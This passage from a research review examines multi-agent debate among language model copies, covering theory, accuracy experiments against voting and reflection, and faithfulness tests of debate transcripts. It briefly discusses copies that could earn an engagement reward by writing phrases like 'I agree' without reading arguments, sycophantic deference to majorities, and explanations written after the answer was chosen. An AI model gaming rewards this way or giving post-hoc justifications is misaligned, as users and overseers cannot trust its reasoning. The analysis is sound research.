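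The theorem is about one copy's belief, so the effect on the group's vote has to be worked out separately. If three copies each start with a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 against, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. After one round in which every copy counts all three answers, that falls to 64.6%. The vote gets slightly worse because the copies now count the same answers, so a run of wrong ones lowers all three beliefs together, and here the vote loses more from a fall in belief than it gains from an equal rise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation, which goes slightly too far. If the tallies are 4 for and 6 against, the same round of debate raises the vote's success from 35.2% to 35.4%, though neither change is large enough to matter to a user.

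Choi and colleagues note that self-critique, in which a copy sees only its own previous answer, also follows a martingale. The copy adds a count for that answer as if it were new evidence. As its total count grows, each later answer has less effect, so the copy becomes more settled without becoming more accurate on average.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof holds only if the answers a copy reads are right, on average, as often as its own. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, but other layouts may not. Choi and colleagues give the example of three copies in a line, where each reads only itself and its neighbours. Each copy starts with one count for the right answer and one against. If only the copy at one end answers correctly, the copies' beliefs in the right answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, starting from that end. The middle copy's belief is now above the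 average of the three copies it reads, so its expected belief falls in the next round. Even if the copies start with different beliefs, the right answer's expected share of the group's pooled counts stays constant, as long as every copy has the same total number of counts and reads all the others.

A more important assumption is that each answer adds one count, however good or bad the argument for it. B's explanation of the first-Sunday rule has the same weight as "15:15" with no explanation. The theory therefore assumes that copies cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, and much of the dispute about debate is over whether they can. If they can't, the theory shows that exchanging answers does not help on average. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have this ability, though Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat on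 most of their benchmarks.

### Critical skill

Liu and colleagues add the missing ability to the tally. After reading the other replies, a copy also adds a fixed number of counts, m, according to its own assessment of them. If the assessment gives the right answer more than its existing share of those counts, expected belief rises. With δ for the surplus, and each peer's answer still worth one count, the expected new belief is

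p + δ / (S + m + n).

The copy with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 against has two peers and gives two counts to its own assessment. If the assessment only repeats the copy's existing belief, it puts 1.2 of those two counts on the right answer, and the expected belief stays at 0.6. If it puts 1.6 there, δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises to 0.629. If persuasive errors mislead the assessment, δ is negative, and the same equation predicts that debate lowers the copy's expected belief in the right answer.

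This formalizes the hope that dialogue exposes errors. Checking a suggestion is often easier than coming up with it, so a copy that overlooks the first-Sunday rule when answering alone may still put its extra counts on 15:15 after reading B's reply.

The gains shrink as the debate continues. If δ stays at 0.4, the next two rounds add about 0.022 and 0.018, because the same surplus is a smaller share of a growing tally. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a constant surplus, their guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They use this result, together with rising correlation, to explain why debates tend to peak early and sometimes decline. But the slowdown is partly due to the tally, which never drops old counts. A real copy that reads a conclusive refutation can abandon its answer at once, so language models need not follow this logarithmic pattern.

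### Confidence and diversity

Zhu and colleagues instead change the weight of each answer. Every copy reports its confidence, and its peers add that amount to their tallies rather than a full count. In the earlier example, the tally was 6 to 4 and there were two peers. If right answers come with a confidence of 1 and wrong answers with 0.5, the three possible beliefs become 0.667, 0.609 and 0.545, and their weighted average is 0.619. If the two confidences are swapped, so that copies are more confident when wrong, the average falls to 0.580.

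Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that if confidence is higher on average for right answers, a copy's expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises. Their proof treats the average of a ratio as if it were the ratio of two averages, and the theorem can fail in unusual cases. Suppose a copy has one count for the right answer and one against it, and reads one peer that is right half the time. The peer's wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.5. Its right answers have a confidence of either 1 or 0.02, equally often, for an average of 0.51. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but the copy's expected belief drops from 0.5 to 0.493. The general idea still holds when confidence is clearly and consistently higher for right answers.

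Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained copies of a model to report better-calibrated confidence scores and to use the scores other copies reported. During training, the copies began to ignore each other's reasoning and output only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded words and phrases that suggest engagement, such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". This may have encouraged the copies to pay attention to each other's replies, but a copy could also earn the reward by writing the phrases and ignoring the arguments. Informative confidence scores are also useful without a conversation, since a program could use them to weight the copies' initial votes.

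Zhu and colleagues propose making the answers more diverse before the debate starts. A program collects ten candidate answers instead of five and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. If nine candidates are 16:15 and one is the correct time, 15:15, a random choice of five has only a 50% chance of including the correct one, while the diverse choice always includes it. The debate then updates the tallies in the same way as before, so a lone correct answer still can't win unless the copies have some critical skill or informative confidence.

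Their proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate is more likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. This is plausible for hard questions, where the most popular answer is often wrong. On easy questions, selecting for diversity can discard useful agreement. If seven of ten candidates give the correct time, 15:15, and the other three each give a different wrong time, the most diverse five contain 15:15 only twice. The share of correct answers drops from 70% to 40%, which lowers the copies' expected belief in the correct answer if the debate merely counts answers.

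### What a closed debate cannot recover

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, asks what happens to the evidence during a debate rather than to the answer. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Call the evidence E, the opening replies O₀ and the next round of replies O₁. If the copies write O₁ from O₀ alone, without another look at the evidence, then

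I(E; O₁) ≤ I(E; O₀).

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A reader who has the earlier round of replies, O₀, learns nothing more about the evidence from the later round, O₁, because the copies produced O₁ from O₀ and chance. Both rounds together are therefore worth exactly as much as O₀ alone. They are also worth at least as much as O₁ alone, since the reader could ignore O₀. So O₁ cannot be worth more than O₀.

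Suppose the three museum copies are shown the notice once, none of their opening replies mentions first Sundays, and the program then removes the notice. However long the copies talk, they can recover the rule only by a lucky guess. Shin lists four conditions for such a closed system: the copies share their weights, they receive the evidence only at the start, each round depends only on the one before, and the program combines the replies symmetrically. The ceiling doesn't depend on the copies being identical, as Shin accepts that a closed debate between different models also cannot exceed the information in its opening replies.

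A step that merges different transcripts into the same output, as a vote or a summary does, loses information about the evidence only if the text it discards contains some that the remaining text lacks. Shin's further claim that every such step must lose information is too strong, because a summary that removes only greetings and repetition merges many transcripts but may lose nothing about the evidence.

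The inequality is sound, but it covers fewer debates than the paper's broad language suggests. The debate prompts of both Choi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues repeat the question in every round, including any passage that is part of it. The museum copies also reread the notice each time. Shin states in a corollary that the bound does not apply when a protocol consults the evidence again. A companion theorem shows that information cannot fall if each round keeps all the earlier text and adds material written with access to the evidence. Many ordinary debates fit neither theorem, because the copies see the evidence again but their new replies replace the old ones. In those debates, the information in the replies can go up or down.

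Shin suggests extending the bound to long reasoning traces, arguing that each step compresses what came before. But a model normally still has the original prompt in its context when it generates each word, so its trace is not a closed chain either. The warning applies better to systems that delete or summarise documents to save space, because any detail missing from a summary is unavailable to later steps that rely on that summary.

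Even in a closed debate, more computation can improve an answer without adding information. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so finding them adds no information in this technical sense, but it takes work and helps someone who needs the factors. Similarly, the museum notice already determines the answer 15:15, but a copy has to combine three rules to work it out. Copies that had quoted all three rules correctly could fix a subtraction error in a later round even if the program had removed the notice.

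Shin defines faithfulness as the mutual information between the evidence and the replies, which is not what the word usually means. A reply that copied out the whole notice would score highly but reveal nothing about how the system chose its answer. Mutual information does not measure groundedness either. A reply that reversed every statement in the notice by a fixed rule would be entirely false, but it would contain as much information as an accurate copy, because a reader who knew the rule could reconstruct the original.

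A fall in mutual information may also be harmless. A vote between four options can carry at most two bits, however long the evidence is, and that may be all the user wants. Shin measures groundedness with a separate score for how well the evidence supports each claim, and acknowledges that this score does not estimate mutual information. The measurements therefore cannot directly confirm the theorem and have to be judged separately from it.

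### Keeping only the points of agreement

Many debates aim for consensus, which can itself remove information. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare a judge who reads a full debate with one who reads only the points on which the debaters agree. They prove that an ideal judge, who makes the best possible use of any text, can never do better with only the agreed points, because a judge with the full transcript could ignore the disagreements and decide as the other judge would. Seeing only the agreed points is strictly worse if the disagreements would sometimes have reversed the decision.

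In the museum debate, only B's opening reply mentions first Sundays. A summary of the agreed points would leave out the sentence about them, the only useful one in the transcript. Working from that summary, even a perfect judge who had not seen the notice would answer 16:15.

Real judges, unlike ideal ones, may overlook a decisive sentence in a long transcript or believe a confident falsehood, so a shorter version could help them. Disagreement does not always make a debate informative. Chen and colleagues also show that when each debater tries to win regardless of the truth, the debate can settle into a state where the messages give the judge no information about the right answer. An ideal judge would then ignore the debate and do exactly as well as without it.

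Chen and colleagues use these results to rank collaborative debate above consensus-seeking debate, and both above competitive debate. The ranking is less informative than it looks because they assess competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best. They acknowledge that competitive debate has helped judges in some experiments, and their proof shows only that the incentive to win does not guarantee this.

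## Accuracy experiments: debate, self-critique and personas against equal computing effort

According to the tally theory, exchanging answers helps only if the copies can distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Experiments on whether real models can do this have produced very different results, largely because researchers compared the dialogue with different baselines.

### The claims of 2023

Du and colleagues gave 100 school maths problems to GPT-3.5. A single copy got 77% right, three copies taking a vote got 81%, and three copies debating got 85%. Debate's four-point lead over voting was about as large as the standard error of either figure. Each debater also wrote more than one answer, while each voter wrote one, so the extra computation could account for some of the gain.

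For self-critique, Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. Most of it came from open-ended tasks such as writing conversational replies, which were often scored by reader preference. GPT-4's accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. To check whether extra drafts explained the gains, they compared the refined text with four unrefined drafts, and people preferred the refined text to all four. This is a reasonable control for writing, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because readers can prefer a wrong answer.

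Wang and colleagues tested personas inside a single GPT-4 response. When the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions, using personas raised the share of correct answers from 74.6% to 79.9%. On logic puzzles, personas raised accuracy from 57.7% to 68.3%, but simply telling the model to think step by step reached 65.8%. Staging a conversation makes a response longer, so a fair test would compare it with a single-voice response of similar length.

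Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review. Some earlier experiments that found improvements had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing right answers, but it can't be done when a user asks a real question, because there is no answer key.

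The same paper compared debate with voting at equal numbers of replies. With six replies from GPT-3.5, debate scored 83.2% on school maths and voting scored 85.3%. With nine replies, debate scored 83.0% and voting rose to 88.2%.

### What a fair comparison needs

The museum debate produced nine replies, three from each copy. One fair comparison is to collect nine separate answers and take a vote, which researchers call self-consistency. Another is to have each copy reflect on its own answer for two rounds without seeing the others' answers. If debate beats a single answer but not independent reflection, the benefit came from the second and third attempts.

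Counting replies still understates how much computing debate uses, because every copy of the model also has to read what the others wrote. A stricter count uses tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

Debate might also produce the right answer to a question like the museum one, where a vote on the opening answers fails. The experiments therefore have to test whether debate corrects such failures more often than it turns a correct majority wrong.

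### Voting before anyone speaks

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning. They compared a vote on the opening answers with nine versions of debate, one for each combination of three layouts and three lengths.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
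|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine debates | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The vote was more accurate on average with both models. It needed five replies, whereas a two-round debate in which every copy takes part needs fifteen.

However, the average overstates how much debate lowers Qwen's accuracy. On the arithmetic questions, the vote scored 99% and the debate method with the highest average scored 76%. Without those questions, the same debate method averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%, though the debate uses three times as many replies. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead even without the arithmetic questions. The vote and the best debate were also nearly level on school maths with a larger Qwen model (32 billion weights instead of seven billion), at 94.3% and 94.0%.

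Choi and colleagues also gave the copies different personas. On medical questions, copies without personas scored 79.4% by voting. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and up to 84.2% after debating. So 3 points of the largest gain, 4.8 points, came before any copy had read another's answer, and the rest may be a real benefit of discussion. But on school maths, a team with a mathematician and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and no more than 89.0% by debating.

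### A single answer as the rival

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debate used about six calls to the model. The first baseline was a single reply to a prompt that asked the model to think step by step.

Du and colleagues' debate method beat that single reply in 5 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in 16 and lost in 15. None of the other four methods won more often. One of them, which sets an "angel" against a "devil" before a judge, never won.

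These results are more consistent with the early claims than they seem. When Zhang and colleagues used a baseline prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, debate with GPT-4o-mini outperformed it in 34 of 45 comparisons. Much of debate's apparent benefit had come from using this weaker baseline. The new test has the reverse problem, because some of the original debate prompts don't ask for step-by-step reasoning either, and adding the request improved their results.

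Voting over several step-by-step answers was an even stronger baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, it was the best method on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. Debate methods led by about two points on each of the other two, a set of competition maths problems and a collection of questions from human exams. Adding more debate rounds or more copies of the model seldom changed the outcome.

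One debate system, AgentVerse, clearly outperformed the single reply at programming, solving 85.6% of the problems in a coding benchmark compared with 78.0%. But AgentVerse runs the programs it writes and shows the results to the copies. Those results come from outside the model, and a single copy with the same tool could use them too.

Li and colleagues compared four multi-agent arrangements using an open model with seven billion weights, and likewise found that a more complicated structure did not consistently improve reasoning.

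### The same copies, without the conversation

Debate gives a model the chance to revise its answer, and a comparison with voting alone doesn't control for this. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) added that control in *The Cost of Consensus*. They had ten copies of a model each answer and then revise twice, before taking a vote. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, confidence scores and shortened explanations. In independent reflection, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy saw solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

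One test, GSM-Hard, consists of school maths problems with large, awkward numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and econometrics.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Independent reflection | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
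| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

In the first row, debate gained 33 points over a single answer, but copies of Qwen that never communicated gained 35, and copies that read solutions to unrelated problems gained nearly 38. Without these controls, the 33 points would have been wrongly credited to debate. The unrelated solutions were coherent worked examples, so they may have helped Qwen with method, but reading other copies' work on the actual problem gave no advantage over reading them.

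Independent reflection beat debate in all six rows, although the two differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Reflection also used less than half as many tokens. For the Qwen model on GSM-Hard, debate used about 18,200 tokens per problem and reflection about 5,400.

A single copy could compete with debating copies when it had room to reason. One copy of Qwen, told to work carefully and check its reasoning, scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, while ten debating copies scored 60.7% with 17,401. But with the same approach, Qwen scored only 43.5% on GSM-Hard, and Ministral did worse than with a plain single answer.

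The design may have handicapped debate, because each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another's explanation, which can cut off the step that contains the correction. Debate's earlier six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard also disappeared when the researchers made Qwen's word choices more random. Reflection fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%, a lead too small to count as a win.

The failure does not seem limited to the smallest models. In a trial on GSM-Hard, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with reflection. By the last round the copies agreed almost completely, and no group changed its answer. All of these models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at judging another copy's argument.

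### When the right answer is present but loses

A group of copies can vote for a wrong answer even when one of them has given the correct one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure how often this happens with the "oracle gap", which is the number of questions for which at least one of the ten final answers is right, minus the number for which the vote is right. The name refers to an imaginary oracle that always picks the correct answer if any copy has given it.

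After Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, at least one copy had the right answer for 53.0% of the questions, but the vote was right for only 20.7%. In the museum example, one copy out of ten might still give the right answer, 15:15, while the other nine split between wrong times and the most common wrong time wins the vote.

The gap was often wider without debate, so a wide gap does not by itself show that debate did harm. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's gap was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 after independent reflection. The reflecting copies kept more varied answers, so the right answer was more often still among them, usually in a minority. A debate can close the gap by eliminating the right answer.

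Multiple-choice questions also inflate the measure. If ten copies guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 94% of the time, so a correct answer among the ten doesn't show that any copy knew it. The high score would come almost entirely from the oracle's ability to recognize the right answer.

GSM-Hard is more informative because a copy is unlikely to guess a large number correctly. At least one Ministral copy started with the right answer on 57% of its questions. Two rounds of independent reflection raised this to 67%, while two rounds of debate lowered it to 53%. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in 96 of the 100 cases that reflection solved and debate did not, at least one debater had started with the right answer. In 56 of the cases, most of the debaters had, so a majority vote on their opening answers would have been correct.

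### How the exchange loses right answers

Wynn and colleagues had groups of three models debate everyday reasoning problems, exam questions and school maths, and compared the accuracy of their votes before and after two rounds. Three copies of the small Mistral 7B model fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on the exam questions. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B lost between three and five percentage points on all three tests. With GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the models, accuracy changed by at most one point.

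Across these debates, copies that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A copy was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other copy shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counteract this by telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction didn't help, and in many cases the harmful changes became more frequent. The models may have been unable to tell which answer was correct, in which case an incentive wouldn't have helped them choose it.

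*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured the influence of a majority more directly. Its puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Three models, usually different ones, propose a role for every character and then discuss the characters one at a time. Because each puzzle has a known solution, the researchers could record whether a model started each discussion with the majority or against it, and whether it ended up right.

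When a model began in a correct majority, it finished with the right answer over 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases in one of the teams. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change.

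The puzzles also produced some of the largest gains in this literature. For puzzles with four characters, the share solved rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it. But Wu and colleagues did not test a condition in which models went through the characters one by one without debating, and working in small steps is known to improve model performance. In their procedure, a supervisor model such as GPT-5 can also settle ties. The 52-point gain therefore can't be attributed to debate alone.

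Deferring to a majority can be reasonable, since the majority is right on most benchmark questions. If every copy adopted the most common opening answer, the debate would use more tokens than a vote on those answers but be just as accurate. Debate can do worse than the opening vote only if some groups abandon a majority answer that was right.

Zhang and colleagues reproduce an exchange that shows how a majority can reverse without any argument and without any copy finding a mistake. Three copies had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". In the next round, the first two switched to "laughter", partly because another copy had suggested it, while the third switched to "pleasure" in deference to them.

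As a remedy, Choi and colleagues made each copy keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen in a two-round debate, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, almost as high as the 76.9% from voting on the initial answers. They also tested a version that could not be used in practice, because it relied on the answer key to freeze every right answer as soon as a copy gave it. With five rounds of debate, this version reached 82.9%. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates what better judgement could achieve, but it shows how much accuracy depended on copies keeping their right answers.

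High agreement after a debate is therefore hard to interpret. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of copies adopted the most common answer among their peers, which they call sycophancy. But according to their appendix, the measure counts every copy that holds that answer, including those that held it from the start. In the case with the 85.5% figure, the copies' opening answers already agreed 87.2% of the time, so most of the agreement came before the debate and is not evidence of sycophancy.

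### Mixing different models

If copies fail because they share blind spots, debates between different models should do better. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write each reply in a debate. With Du and colleagues' method, these mixed debates averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did.

Mixing the two models clearly improved the debate, but that doesn't show debate is the best use of them. Zhang and colleagues compare the result with 72.5%, the average for the two models answering alone. In their tests, though, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with one step-by-step reply per question. An operator who knew which model was better could have used it alone without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report a vote that combined the two models' answers, so it is unclear how much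 of the gain depended on the debate itself.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that the effect of debate depends on which models take part. A team of five Llama and five Ministral copies scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating, compared with 50.0% by reflecting independently and 48.3% for Ministral reflecting alone. This is one of the best results for dialogue in the controlled tests. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 48.0% by debating and 54.5% by reflecting. Teams of Qwen and Llama did worse than Qwen by itself on both tests. Each result comes from one run of about 100 questions, so the GSM-Hard gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

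Debate had equally uneven effects in Wynn and colleagues' teams that combined different models. In a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas, debate scored 4.4 points higher than a vote on school maths. In a team of one Llama and two Mistrals, it lowered accuracy on exam questions by 12 points.

### Training a model to use disagreement

Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model to debate itself. During training, the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a program selects two of them. In the more successful version, it selects one with the most common result and one with the second most common. The model then sees both and gives a final answer. Training rewards correct results at both stages, so the model is rewarded for choosing the correct one of two conflicting solutions, even if it is the less common one.

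Five copies of each model worked on four sets of competition maths problems, with one round of debate. After ordinary training, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after debating. With the self-debate training, it averaged 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debating. A 4-billion-weight model gained 3.5 points from debating after the self-debate training and almost nothing after ordinary training.

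This is the best evidence here that exchange can add something to a vote on the same opening answers, and it is what the theory of critical skill predicts. The experiment had no independent reflection control, though, so part of the 4.9 points may come from having a second attempt. Debate also doesn't clearly beat voting when voting gets more samples. Without debate, the trained 8-billion-weight model reached 65.0% when the researchers took a vote over 32 answers on three of the tests and four answers on the fourth. Debate had used ten replies per question, so voting used more replies on three tests and fewer on the fourth, and nobody has yet compared the two methods at equal computing effort.

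Training models to reason at length may also help them weigh one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested their procedure on Qwen3 8B, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. On MMLU-Hard, an opening vote scored 86.0%, independent reflection 87.0% and debate 90.0%. On GSM-Hard, debate scored lowest, at 72.0%. Debate's lead over reflection on MMLU-Hard was only three questions out of 100, which is a reason to test stronger reasoning models but doesn't show that debate suits them.

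### A panel of physicians in one model

The most striking claim for role-playing comes from medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of a patient and must ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before it gives a diagnosis. A separate model has the full case file and provides findings on request.

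One diagnostic system has a single model play five physicians. The first ranks the possible diseases, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the panel diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, compared with about 20% for practising physicians working without reference material or colleagues.

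Without the panel, o3 already reached 78.6% accuracy, and the panel added little more than one percentage point. The comparison with physicians therefore doesn't isolate the panel's contribution. The panel had a larger effect on spending, which fell from about $7,850 per case to about $2,400. A persona whose job is to question expensive tests is likely to save money, and a plain instruction to one voice might achieve some of the same saving.

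A more expensive version ran several panels and combined their conclusions, which raised accuracy to 85.5% at about $7,200 per case. That gain involves repeated sampling as well as role-play. Across the models tested, the panel improved accuracy by an average of about 11 percentage points, and weaker models benefited more than o3 did. The roles may have given the weaker models a diagnostic routine that o3 already followed without being told to.

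The medical task suits a panel better than the maths and exam benchmarks do, because each test result brings new information and the system has to decide what to find out next. Dividing the work into proposing, doubting and budgeting has an obvious use here. To find out whether the physicians' conversation matters, researchers would need to give a single voice the same checklist, budget and number of tokens, and let it order the same tests.

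## Tests of whether the written exchange explains the answer

Whether or not a debate improves the answer, it leaves a transcript that people may want to use as an explanation. The transcript explains the answer only if the reasons in it influenced the answer. Researchers test this by changing part of the transcript and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planted hints and damaged reasoning

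In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models working alone. They showed the models a series of worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A. On the next question the models leaned towards A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The experimenters could remove the pattern and see the answers change back, so, as in the choice-blindness studies, they knew about a cause that the explanations left out.

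In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the part they had removed or changed. The models relied on the written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less.

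Both designs assume that one model writes all the reasoning. In a debate, a copy reads other copies' reasoning before writing its own, and what it reads can affect its answer very differently from what it writes. Suppose an experimenter deletes A's sentence about rereading the museum notice, and A still answers 15:15. By the older test, A's reasoning made no difference. But B's explanation of the first-Sunday rule is still in A's prompt and may be the whole reason for A's answer. A test for debate has to change what a copy reads and what it writes separately.

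Debate also introduces hints, because each copy sees the others' answers in every round. Following such a hint isn't necessarily a fault, since the answer usually comes with an argument, which may be right.

### Stopping a copy before it writes

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of this kind on three open models, Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 2,400 questions. A third of the questions cover knowledge and reasoning, a third moral and political judgement, and a third safety, mostly requests that a model should or should not refuse. Of the 2,400 questions, 700 have no agreed answer, so a change of position on them shows influence but not whether the influence was good.

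Three copies of one model answered each question and then debated for three rounds, with independent reflection as the control.

The main test uses replies in which a copy changed its answer. The program keeps the prompt the copy read, deletes everything the copy wrote in reply, and adds the opening of a final-answer line. The researchers record which option the network gives the highest probability. If this is the answer the copy eventually gave, the copy already favoured it before writing any explanation.

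| Model | Already favoured the new answer, debate | Already favoured the new answer, reflection | Average difference on the same questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 |

The last column covers only questions whose answers changed in both conditions, so the gap can't come simply from debate and reflection changing the answers to different questions.

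Most of the questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the new answer about half the time. The reflection figures are lower because a reflecting copy has read nothing from anyone else and usually still favours its old answer when it starts to write. It then changes its answer while writing, either because the writing helps or because of the program's random word choices.

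Writing may still have influenced some of the changed answers in debate. About a third of the Qwen copies that changed their answers, and slightly more than half of the Gemma copies, did not yet favour the new answer after reading. The measurement is also imperfect. Even when the researchers left a copy's whole explanation in place, the forced answer matched the written one for only 86.8% of Llama's changes in debate. For copies that kept their old answers, the match was 97–99% before they wrote anything.

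With Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the copy's reasoning with other text. One version repeated "Let me work through this carefully." The gap between debate and reflection stayed large, at 62.9% against 15.6%, so extra words alone did not remove it.

The other version used reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question in the same subject area. This nearly closed the gap, which Batra and colleagues take as evidence that the effect disappears when the reasoning is arbitrary. But the debate figure fell only to 52.6%, while the reflection figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. Irrelevant reasoning may have weakened the copies' preference for their old answers, which would move both figures towards 50% on two-option questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether debating copies had settled on an answer when they finished reading.

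The test needs a fixed list of options, so it leaves out questions with numerical answers, where written steps are most likely to affect the answer. A copy may be able to choose between "refuse" and "comply" at once, but it often has to write out a long calculation to get the result. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a reply in a debate about mathematics comes too late to change the answer.

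### What persuades the reader

To find out what had influenced the copies' answers, Batra and colleagues edited the messages the copies read. One version contained only the other copies' final answers, and another contained their reasoning without the final-answer line. The researchers compared each version with a prompt containing no message from another copy.

Batra and colleagues measured the effect in logits, a logarithmic scale for odds. With Qwen, a bare answer moved the reader 0.59 logits towards the other copy's position, which multiplies the odds of adopting it by about 1.8. The reasoning alone moved it 1.31 logits, multiplying the odds by about 3.7, and the full message moved it 1.95 logits. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. They give Llama's figure only for questions about values, where it was 66%.

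These shares probably overstate the effect of the argument itself, because removing the last line of a solution does not hide its conclusion if an earlier sentence includes "so last admission is 15:15". The two effects also add up to the effect of the full message only in Qwen. The full message had a larger effect than its parts combined in Llama, and a smaller one in Gemma. The result is still evidence against the tally theory, in which copies merely count the answers they see. The copies respond to the accompanying text, which may persuade them even if it is incorrect.

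How a message is labelled also affects the answer. Batra and colleagues swapped the text labelled as the copy's own previous opinion with the text labelled as another copy's, without changing the wording of either. Labelling a text as the copy's own moved the copy towards it by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between two and four. Moving the text within the prompt had almost no effect.

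People are also more critical of their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them, and this helps them reject invalid ones. The test on models measured only how much the label shifted a preference, so it does not show that presenting a draft as another solver's work makes a copy of the model better at finding mistakes.

The description of the other copy also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers introduced it as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record mattered more than the title in all three models, and a professor with a poor record persuaded less than a speaker with no description. Weighing advice by the speaker's record is sensible when the record can be checked, but the copies could not check it, and whoever writes the prompt can make one up.

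Batra and colleagues also traced the influence inside the networks. They stopped all later text from attending to the other copies' messages. Attention is the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words when it computes the next one. Blocking it removed the messages' whole effect in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry information forward by a different route, so an audit of attention alone would have missed the rest.

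### What an early answer shows

Many copies did not need to write an explanation to change their answers. If A already favours 15:15 when an experimenter stops it just after it has read B's reply, A's sentence about rereading the notice came too late to cause the change. This fits the prediction that a copy chooses its answer first and justifies it afterwards.

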